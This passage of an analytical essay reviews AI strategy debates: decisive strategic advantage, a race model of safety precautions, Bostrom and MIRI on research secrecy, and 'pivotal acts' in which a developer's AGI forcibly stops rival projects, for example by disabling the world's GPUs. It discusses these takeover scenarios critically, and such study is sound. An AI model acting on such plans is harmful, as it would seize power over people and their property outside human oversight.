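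Copying may take time even if the rival can see what the leader is doing. Bostrom thought a rival using a different approach might need many months to switch. Larks asked why it couldn't run the leader's code, since any organisation able to spy that well is probably a government and can afford a team to reverse-engineer the rest. Daniel Filan replied some years later that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might need particular computing resources. Computing resources matter more as projects get larger, because a thief can run a stolen program written for a personal computer on another one, but can do little with a program that needs an enormous data centre without having one.

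Avoiding detection can also slow a project down. Discussing international collaboration, Bostrom argued that a well-funded joint project would have a good chance of winning even if nobody could monitor every rival, especially if rivals had to stay small and secretive to avoid being found. But a hidden team loses much less by staying small if AGI needs only a personal computer and the right idea.

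### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could gain a decisive advantage at all, hidden or not. In his reply, published in Grace's introduction to the discussion, he argued that new technologies usually spread around the world, or in wartime perhaps stay within one country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It usually sells or leases the technology, because wider use makes the technology more valuable. In a war, selling might help the enemy, but countries can still share technology with allies, which tends to leave a handful of large blocs.

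Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why. Bostrom's main explanation was a sudden jump in productivity. Christiano's 10,000-fold increase for a billion-dollar team was his rough estimate of the jump needed to outcompete the rest of the world. Treating the budget as a rough measure of the team's output, and using Bostrom's figure of about $60 trillion for annual world output, the calculation is:

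$1 billion × 10,000 = $10 trillion, or about a sixth of world output

Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A participant named diegocaleiro argued that the requirement was too strong, for three reasons. First, a project might need to dominate only a well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, rather than control half of it. Second, a project that could steal faster than the world economy grew could eventually capture most new wealth without producing it. Third, the project might need even less power if its aim is only to stop competition from eroding what people value.

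Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He said theft would require the team to be better at stealing than everyone else. AI seemed to him more suited to production than to war, which also needs heavy investment in people and equipment. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. Diegocaleiro replied that a thief can also weaken the people trying to stop it, citing the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and undermined coordination among the rest.

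Christiano saw one realistic way for a small company to win. If people suddenly discovered that AI research ability was far more valuable than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. This could happen only if others failed to see it coming, so the danger depends more on whether outsiders understand the value of the project's work than on whether its building is hidden. He also accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

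A higher cost would mean that fewer groups could afford to try, but a decisive advantage would be easier for each of them to reach. They would start much closer to being able to compete with the world. By the same calculation, a project with a $100 billion budget would need only a 100-fold increase to reach $10 trillion.

Grace separately argued that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because its copies might work for many different owners, as usually happens with successful technologies. She thought the inventor of writing, for example, should probably not have kept it secret to try to take power, even though writing must have looked like a way to accelerate further progress.

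In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a 2015 review, Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that a rapid takeover was worth taking seriously but had not settled whether it would happen. The review cites Hanson's argument that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. It also cites Grace's finding of surprisingly little evidence that more research funding reliably speeds up a technology, which matters because in Bostrom's model extra effort after the crossover translates directly into faster growth.

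The debate later moved from small companies to countries. In 2025, Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, published by Forethought, considered whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, leaving aside the possibility that others would intervene by force. A commenter argued that spying and leaks happen at an ordinary human pace, so if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, its ideas would not leak a hundred times faster. A lead of a few months would then be worth much more than it is now. But if rivals' progress sped up too, they would need less time to cover the same ground, so a lead of several months would be harder to keep.

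### What came true and what depended on the personal computer

Bostrom's first condition has been met, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, is an example. Brundage quotes him as suggesting that AI might hit a wall of complexity and end up no smarter than people, with only faster access to knowledge. But in 2023 Bengio signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, also reports that senior national security leaders discussed how AI could affect deterrence and national power. That shows official interest, but not that agencies monitor individual researchers as Bostrom expected.

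The prompt nationalization Bostrom predicted has not happened, and in December 2026 the leading American projects still belong to private companies. He expected it only if a project showed sufficient progress, so the prediction has not strictly failed, but nationalization may have been the wrong thing to expect. Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in higher education, called the passage politically naive, above all for assuming that technology firms were not already closely tied to national security (Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*). A government that already works closely with a company may be able to learn about its systems and influence its plans without owning it.

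Tracking the leading project is easier than preventing all AI work. That claim never depended on AI being cheap, and high costs have strengthened it. If only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs, an agency has fewer possible leaders to watch and more physical evidence about each, including satellite images. The leading AI projects now resemble what Bostrom expected of brain emulation projects.

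Bostrom's contrast between AI and emulation did depend on the assumption that a personal computer could be enough to develop AI, as did much of his emphasis on tracing individuals. So did the worry Larks raised that a country could leave a joint AI project with little more than some stolen thumb drives, whereas a country leaving a joint nuclear project would have to build reactors and obtain fissile material. A thumb drive can still carry a finished model, but training its successor at the same scale takes many chips.

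The premise still holds for part of the work, because researchers can develop a new idea with pen and paper or test it on a small model. A government trying to stop all such research would still have to watch people. Monitoring large sites would catch a small team only if its idea eventually needed a large training run.

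## 2013–2018: Secrecy among researchers and between rivals

Like governments, competing developers and other researchers might learn about an AGI project. Competitors want to know how far it has got, and researchers can use whatever it publishes. Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how much both groups should know, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its own research private.

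### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random capability for building AI, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

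Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level slightly below s − Δ. The rival therefore compares two expected payoffs:

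overtaking: s − Δ

conceding: s × (1 − e)

Conceding is at least as good when s is no greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The rival's payoff would be 0.2 whether it overtook or conceded, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins, but there is still a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake by choosing one just under 0.4. Its payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for conceding. If the two teams were equally capable, the leader would take no precautions.

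### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case, which they called public information, with two others. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with no information, it doesn't know even that. They thought the no-information case was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

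A team with no information has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Suppose one of two such teams lowers its safety by a small amount, x. Its chance of winning rises by x ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting the rival win. But it was going to win half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of x ÷ 2. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ ÷ 2e. With public information, the average lead is μ ÷ 3, so the leader's average safety is only μ ÷ 3e. (Both results assume that no team reaches complete safety.)

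The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Having no information is always safest, but whether private or public information is worse depends on the circumstances. With private information, only teams with low capability take large risks, and such a team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, even two strong teams take large risks when their capabilities are close. But if enmity is low, even a small lead lets the leader be fairly safe, so public information can be safer than private information, as in the third row. This advantage disappears as capability becomes more important.

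In this model, learning about a rival can increase the danger even if it reveals nothing about how to build AI. This is a reason to hide how advanced a project is, as distinct from its methods. An expensive project is easier for rivals to see, which usually makes the race more dangerous. But the expense also keeps teams out, and the danger rises with the number of teams when information is either public or absent. A few conspicuous projects can therefore be safer than several hidden ones. When enmity is 1 and μ is 2, the chance of disaster is 42% for two teams with public information and 60% for five teams with no information.

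The model omits the possibility that teams could steal ideas, publish them or buy more computers. It assumes that all teams recognise the danger and know exactly how safe they are, and that precautions always slow them down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, disputed the last assumption, arguing that an AI might need to be safe in some respects to work well in the real world. Another participant suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

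Enforceable agreements are probably the most important omission. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than they would in a race, but they don't model this. In the example above, if both teams committed to complete safety, the leader would still win and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the rival's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the rival could then cheat by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, winning the race and getting almost 0.8. The leader would therefore need some way to check the rival's precautions. The information that would let the teams stop racing may be hard to separate from information that makes an unregulated race worse. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

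### Bostrom on openness

By 2016 people were arguing publicly about how open AI research should be. The newly founded laboratory OpenAI had made openness part of its name, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves, and that many people reasonably feared concentrating the power to build AGI in a few hands. The most thorough contribution was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which was circulating as a draft in 2016. Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean promptly releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, but he also considered openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals.

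Bostrom thought a laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed up AI somewhat, because others could build on its work. A rule forcing everyone to publish might not speed it up, since companies would have less reason to invest in ideas that competitors could copy. Faster progress would leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than others. But people alive now would get the benefits of AI sooner, and a safe superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes. Bostrom gave all these effects little weight because he expected small changes in openness to affect the speed of progress only modestly.

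He was more concerned about racing. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, and more of them will be close to the front. If the leader needs six months to design and test a way of controlling its otherwise finished AI, it can take that time with a year's lead, but with only a month's lead, doing so would let a less careful developer overtake it. The same applies if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

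Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubted that having many advanced AIs would keep people safe. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. Some technology might also be much easier to attack with than to defend against, and somebody would be more likely to use it in a world with many independent powers. He judged that these political effects, on balance, counted against openness as a way to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe, though he called the whole analysis tentative.

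### Whether ideas or hardware are scarce

How openness affects small and large projects depends on what they lack. If they lack hardware, publishing the algorithms gives an advantage to whoever can buy the most computers. Bostrom noted that computing power is easy to buy and that governments can control it to some extent. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a crucial discovery than to control most of the world's computers.

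If projects lack ideas, publication helps small groups more than large ones. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he admitted was too simple to be realistic. In the model, AI requires a certain number of key ideas, and each researcher has the same chance, say 10%, of finding any one of them in a given period. A team of ten then has about a 65% chance of finding a particular idea. If everyone else's work is public and only one idea is missing, the team is about 6.5 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher. If nobody publishes and each project must find five ideas itself, the team is about 12,000 times as likely to succeed.

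A cheap final project to build AGI, like that of Bostrom's lone programmer, depends on what other people have published. Keeping research private makes AGI more expensive for outsiders, who have to repeat the work. Large organisations can afford this better than small ones, so secrecy also helps concentrate AI among them.

### Outside supervision and partial openness

Bostrom saw one clear advantage in letting outsiders look at a project. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, which they can test more directly. Outside experts can correct that bias, and may care more about safety because they don't profit from the AI's performance. An exceptionally careful group might do better without them, but Bostrom added that this argument is easy to abuse because most groups will think they are exceptionally careful whether they are or not. This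 warning fits Dai's objection that nobody could trust a closed team's checks on its own work.

Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare. It also helps a government judge when to take over a project, and Bostrom didn't treat such takeovers as obviously good or bad. Publishing code makes nationalisation less likely, because it leaves a government less to seize and spreads the work across more countries.

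He therefore recommended treating each kind of information separately. Developers should share methods for controlling AI and analyses of its risks if they can do so without revealing too much else. They should also be open about their goals and who makes decisions, since rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. This openness would lower what the race model calls enmity. He found the case for openness about capabilities less clear, because it improves planning but may intensify the race.

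Whether to keep code and scientific results secret might depend on how far away advanced AI is. If it is decades away, anything published now will have spread long before the final stage, so secrecy gains little. A project could start open and close later, but people would then have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the finished technology. Closing an open project may also be harder than the reverse, which is a reason to start closed.

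This recommendation depends on being able to reveal how to control an AI without revealing how the AI works. That may be difficult, because a detailed account of the control methods could explain both.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote much of the announcement with help from other staff.

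The policy covered a new programme that MIRI had started in 2017. The usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI suspected that systems made this way would be too opaque to control. It wanted a different foundation for AI that people could understand from the start, and hoped to find it through "deconfusion", which Soares described as learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave five reasons for keeping the results private:

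1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
2. Its half-formed ideas would not be much use to other people. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, but most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.
3. Researchers would find important ideas sooner if they didn't have to explain and defend them to a wide audience.
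4. Work on understanding AI might also help people make it more powerful, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
5. Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Most of these reasons concern MIRI's own productivity and would hold however much AGI costs and whoever else is building it. Soares compared the policy to that of start-up founders who work in secret for a while because it helps them concentrate.

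The evidence that secrecy made researchers more productive came from MIRI's staff. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and said their discussions ranged more widely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. MIRI was sometimes so cautious that it checked whether logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was safe to publish, although the method had no practical engineering use. Private discussion would reduce the need for such checks, but self-reports can't show whether it led to better research.

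### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The only reason to keep finished results from others is the fear of helping them build more powerful AI. Soares explained this with two analogies.

In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a value lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. This tracks possible errors but doesn't make ordinary calculations faster. If MIRI's ideas were like this, people could use them to make AI safer but not more powerful, so MIRI should publish them as widely as possible.

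Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it doesn't by itself tell anyone how to recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about the theory. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be similar, publishing them might lead to more powerful AI many years later. Soares thought it was very difficult to tell in advance whether an idea was of this kind, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

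This argument holds only if ideas are the bottleneck, so that a rival lacks some insight that MIRI's research could supply. A large company could use a published idea just as well as a small, secret project could, and would often gain more from it. An idea that halves the cost of training saves $500 on a $1,000 run and $50 million on a $100 million run. The case for secrecy is stronger if AGI is cheap, because more people can act on a leaked idea, but it still applies if hardware is expensive, as long as better methods make a large difference. Some later treaty proposals would restrict research on algorithms for the same reason.

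Soares pointed out that the worry would matter less if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to AGI. MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence how people made AI more powerful, and most of their value would come from making deep-learning systems safer. Many people at MIRI thought this was at least plausible, but they disagreed about it, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

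A reader commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) suggested that researchers could be cautious about publishing work on the fundamental nature of intelligence, in case AGI needs new insights, but still publish work that only helps to control systems built with existing methods. This seems better than one rule for all research, because it limits secrecy to work that might produce those insights.

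### What the policy cost

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, outsiders would give less advice, and donors would have less to judge MIRI by. People working on similar problems elsewhere would learn less from MIRI, which would also have to spend time and effort keeping secrets. Soares planned to work on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing down others, but he expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it could accept them now that it had more money and put less emphasis on outreach.

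Readers raised some of the same problems. One thought the policy was very bad for building a research field, though sensible for an institute that only wanted to make progress itself. A doctoral student who planned to work on related questions worried about spending years on something MIRI had already discovered. Another commenter noted that future recruits learn to think about the subject by reading MIRI's published work, and suggested posting even rough notes once they were known to be safe. David Manheim compared the policy to biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so might give attackers ideas.

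The feared loss of funding did not happen in the first two years. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, the year of the announcement, and by late December 2020 it had raised about $6.4 million for that year. However, about two-thirds of the 2020 money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy.

The policy also made MIRI harder to evaluate. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more theoretical research, had predicted how much progress its public work would make in five areas during 2018. In its review of that year, MIRI reported that the results matched the prediction in two areas and fell short in the other three. But it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so it warned readers not to judge its overall progress by these results. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't say how much it would disclose. MIRI described the private programme's progress as "steady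 and significant", though much slower than it wanted, but outsiders had no way to check this.

### How the research turned out

Two years later, MIRI stopped treating the programme as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

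The failure is weak evidence against secrecy. Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, and many open research programmes on hard problems also fail. MIRI still published some of its other work, though most of that was private by default too. But critics who might have spotted a flaw in the theory in 2018 could not examine it, and other researchers could not learn much from the failure without seeing the details. If the ideas did not work, keeping them private also did little to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

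In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The models made it seem more plausible to MIRI's leaders that people could build AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms, a possibility that Soares had set aside. By Soares's reasoning in 2018, the risk of leaking a theoretical insight matters less in that case. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described public communication and policy change as its new top priority, work that requires persuading people rather than avoiding their attention.

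### Secrecy for commercial reasons

Companies may keep a valuable idea private because publishing it lets competitors use it, and the company may then earn less from it. Bostrom nevertheless found in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest AI research, while companies focused on particular applications tended to be more secretive. Publishing helped the big laboratories hire, because talented researchers wanted to build a reputation. It could also be profitable if a company sold something that the new idea made more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and charges for support. None of these reasons depends on whether an idea is dangerous, and a company can become more secretive as soon as publishing stops being profitable.

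Commercial secrecy also differs in what it hides. A company usually wants customers and investors to know what its products can do, but doesn't want competitors to know how they work. It may keep its most capable model unreleased for a time, but most people will know that the company exists. Hiding its methods can preserve its lead, and in the race model a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the company's managers decide how to use that lead, and they may prefer to release the next product sooner.

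A company and a cautious research institute would sometimes make the same decision, such as withholding a much more efficient training method. They would disagree about a safety technique that gave the company an advantage over its competitors. Bostrom's analysis favours sharing it, but the company could earn more by keeping it secret.

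## 2015–2022: Plans for one project to stop all others

Secrecy can preserve a developer's lead, but probably not forever. Once others can build the same AI, one careless group may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the first developer was careful. Yudkowsky concluded that the first careful project would have to use its AGI to keep anyone else from building a dangerous one. Such an action is called a "pivotal act". The term dates from 2015, but according to the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, it became common only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021.

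### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's article *Pivotal act*, on Arbital, a website he used to explain ideas about AI safety, defines the term as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". At first "pivotal" also applied to disasters on that scale, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events. People usually mean an act that ends the danger of somebody destroying the world with AGI, but the definition doesn't mention rival projects, and it would include a way of making people far more intelligent even if no AI were involved.

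The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, each representing a superintelligence. Red aces are good for humanity and black ones are disastrous. The other cards are weaker AIs, and drawing any number of them doesn't remove the aces from the deck. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome, but the change is too small to be pivotal.

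In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would have about 190 years to work on AI safety for every week that passed outside. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be pivotal. Yudkowsky considered a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies borderline.

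He kept the definition strict because he expected people to stretch it. For example, a researcher who preferred to write about robotic lorries putting drivers out of work might justify the topic by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slower growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start an AI arms race. He also used the definition to test proposals for deliberately limited AIs. Google Maps, for example, is completely safe but can't perform a pivotal act. The useful question was which pivotal act developers could limit an AI to performing, so that the AI would be much safer.

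### The argument for acting first

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky observed that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. So he expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Weaker developers would follow, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely everywhere. Building only weak AIs wouldn't help either because, as he had argued in 2008, somebody would eventually build a stronger one. He concluded that while only one or a few developers had AGI, they would have to use it to stop the rest.

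His usual example was disabling all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use. He said he did not advocate this, and called it a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He used it mainly to test proposals for making AI safe, because a method that works only on AIs too weak to do such a thing would not help with the task he thought necessary. To have a lasting effect, the act would also have to keep manufacturers from replacing the chips.

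In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat with anonymous participants in September 2021, Yudkowsky described how AGI might spread. In his scenario, DeepMind would get AGI first, and somebody else would have it a year later, unless someone had already stolen the code. If the second developer was Anthropic, it might also be careful. But within about two years, AGI would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He thought the next group might be as little as three months behind.

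One participant asked why these groups would go ahead when nobody wants an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky answered that many developers found the technology exciting or expected it to be profitable, and didn't believe it would destroy the world. Another participant asked whether public fear could slow the research. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end of it, and feared that officials would respond by trying to build AGI first. The participant pointed out that public opposition had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this fear had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries. His reply gives a reason to doubt that anyone can steer public fear, but it doesn't show that the delay would be short.

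Some people hoped for a "weak" pivotal act, one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no such act exists. In his view, people can't stop all dangerous AI projects on their own, because the developers are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them and don't want to stop. The AI would have to do something that people could not work out for themselves, and an AI able to do that would also be able to kill them. He would therefore accept an AGI that completed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

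This argument moves too quickly from what people cannot do now to what they could never do without a dangerous AI. Part of the obstacle is that other developers and governments don't believe in the danger, and they might change their minds. A fairly weak AI might help by making the evidence clearer or an agreement easier to check. Yudkowsky dismissed one such idea, using a language model to improve public debate on social media, because it would not stop the next developer. He is right that better debate isn't enough by itself, but it could lead governments to take steps they can already take and currently choose not to.

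### MIRI's minimal aligned AGI

An AI is "aligned" if it reliably tries to do what its developers intend. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained why it wanted an aligned AGI with as few abilities as possible. It worked backwards from a good long-term future, asking at each step what would most likely have to come before:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which to decide what future it wants, since people who decide in a hurry are likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
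2. To have that period, it must first end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe at any time.
3. Ending the acute risk period requires some new technology.
4. The likeliest way to get the technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
5. The AGI should have only the abilities those tasks require, because each extra ability makes it harder to align.
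6. To build it, a project needs a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems.
7. Leading researchers must therefore choose, well in advance, a kind of AI that people can understand.

MIRI's research was meant to help with the last step. MIRI planned to share its findings with leading developers, though a year later it adopted nondisclosure by default. It had earlier planned to build a Friendly AI that would pursue humanity's long-term interests by itself. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* who knew MIRI's work recalled that it had switched to the more limited aim around 2016.

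The minimal AGI would leave most of the important decisions to people, who could make them later and with less pressure. The plan therefore requires less of the AI than the old one did, but it requires just as much of the project that controls the AI, because the project would have to act on behalf of people who had not agreed to it.

Working backwards also has a weakness. MIRI assumed a good outcome and asked how it would most likely have come about. Suppose one route has a 3% chance of success and twenty others, all mutually exclusive, have a 1% chance each. The first is the most likely single explanation of success, but the others together are almost seven times as likely. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that other routes existed and deserved some resources. Even so, looking for the single most likely story tends to favour one decisive project over many partial measures.

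### What the project would need

Also in 2017, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. His answer, which MIRI published in 2022, lists six requirements. For each one, Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, distinguished a token effort from an improving one and an adequate one. The adequate level is demanding:

| Requirement | What would be adequate |
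|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | All staff accept secrecy, and people learn only what they need for their work |
| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of doing whatever seems good to them |
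| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited authority within the project |
| Resources | The project can stay two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky based the security requirements on his expectation that the project would spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet safely use for a pivotal act. During that year, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The project would therefore have to screen its staff as governments do for secret work and keep the code on guarded computers with no outside connection. Even a leak of the main ideas could let somebody build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. If a secure project merged with a less secure one, the combined project would be only as secure as the weaker one.

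In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to existing companies. He thought that if 150 employees know an idea, some of them will eventually discuss it with outsiders over a beer. He wanted DeepMind to let small groups keep their discoveries secret, even from the rest of the company, and to promote researchers who didn't publish. At the time, researchers had to publish to gain status and higher salaries, and their publications shortened the time left before AGI. Closing the research in the last few months before AGI would be too late, because rivals would already have nearly everything they needed.

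Yudkowsky put so much weight on trustworthy command because he expected the first AGI to be too limited to defend the world against a true superintelligence. Its operators would have to keep anyone from creating one, so they would need a veto over every powerful use of AGI, including uses that might benefit everyone. If they made a bad decision about who counts as a person with rights, for example, the result might be permanent and worse than extinction. For this reason he advised against trying to create a single global effort like the Manhattan Project. Such a project would have far more computers and researchers than anyone else and could spend an extra ten years on safety, but he saw no way to keep it out of the hands of leaders he didn't trust.

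These requirements conflict. Yudkowsky wanted the technical leaders to be able to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone. This would protect the project from a reckless board, but the board would then be unable to overrule reckless technical leaders. He thought that finding people with the right approach to alignment essentially meant trusting himself or Soares, though he would not have ruled out a project with Christiano in technical command. If he was right that almost nobody else could do the job, outsiders had no good way to judge whether these three were capable of it.

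### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought that planning a pivotal act could do harm long before anyone was able to carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considered an organisation that intends to use AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, through sabotage, threats or other violations of people's property. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to distrust one another. If it developed a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could respond, even if they weren't ready.

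Competitors would also hear about the plan, for instance from people who changed jobs. They would expect the winner to control the future and might fear for their physical safety, so they would take more risks to finish first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a plan would increase enmity between the teams, and the leader would then take fewer precautions for any given lead.

Critch accepted much of the argument for pivotal acts. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. He also thought that humanity should have ways to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency. But he didn't think it followed that an AGI developer should plan or use them. He argued that a developer would probably produce other surprising technology before AGI, and could show it to influential outsiders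 who had not believed it possible. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI.

His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, using the example of an "immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and equipment that shuts down computers running rogue AIs. If one institution imposed this system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. But several states and companies could each design, approve or install part of it. Critch expected the shared approach to be harder to coordinate and didn't predict that it would succeed. He still considered it safer, because the change could happen in stages and no single laboratory would alarm its competitors or the world's militaries by planning to do everything alone.

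Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused. Critch had not answered this, and any scheme that prevents dangerous AI may need force in the end. But it matters who uses it. States already inspect factories and punish people who break the law, and they have some procedures for correcting mistakes. A company that disables other people's computers has no such authority, and states could reasonably treat it as an attacker.

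Several readers thought that Critch had mistaken a disagreement about institutions for an error in reasoning. People who favour pivotal acts generally do so because they doubt that the United Nations or anyone else will act in time. One reader remarked that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another described a trade-off in which a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. At the extremes, a person able to build a perfectly aligned superintelligence at home would need no political support, and a person who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Realistic plans need some of both. Critch liked this framing.

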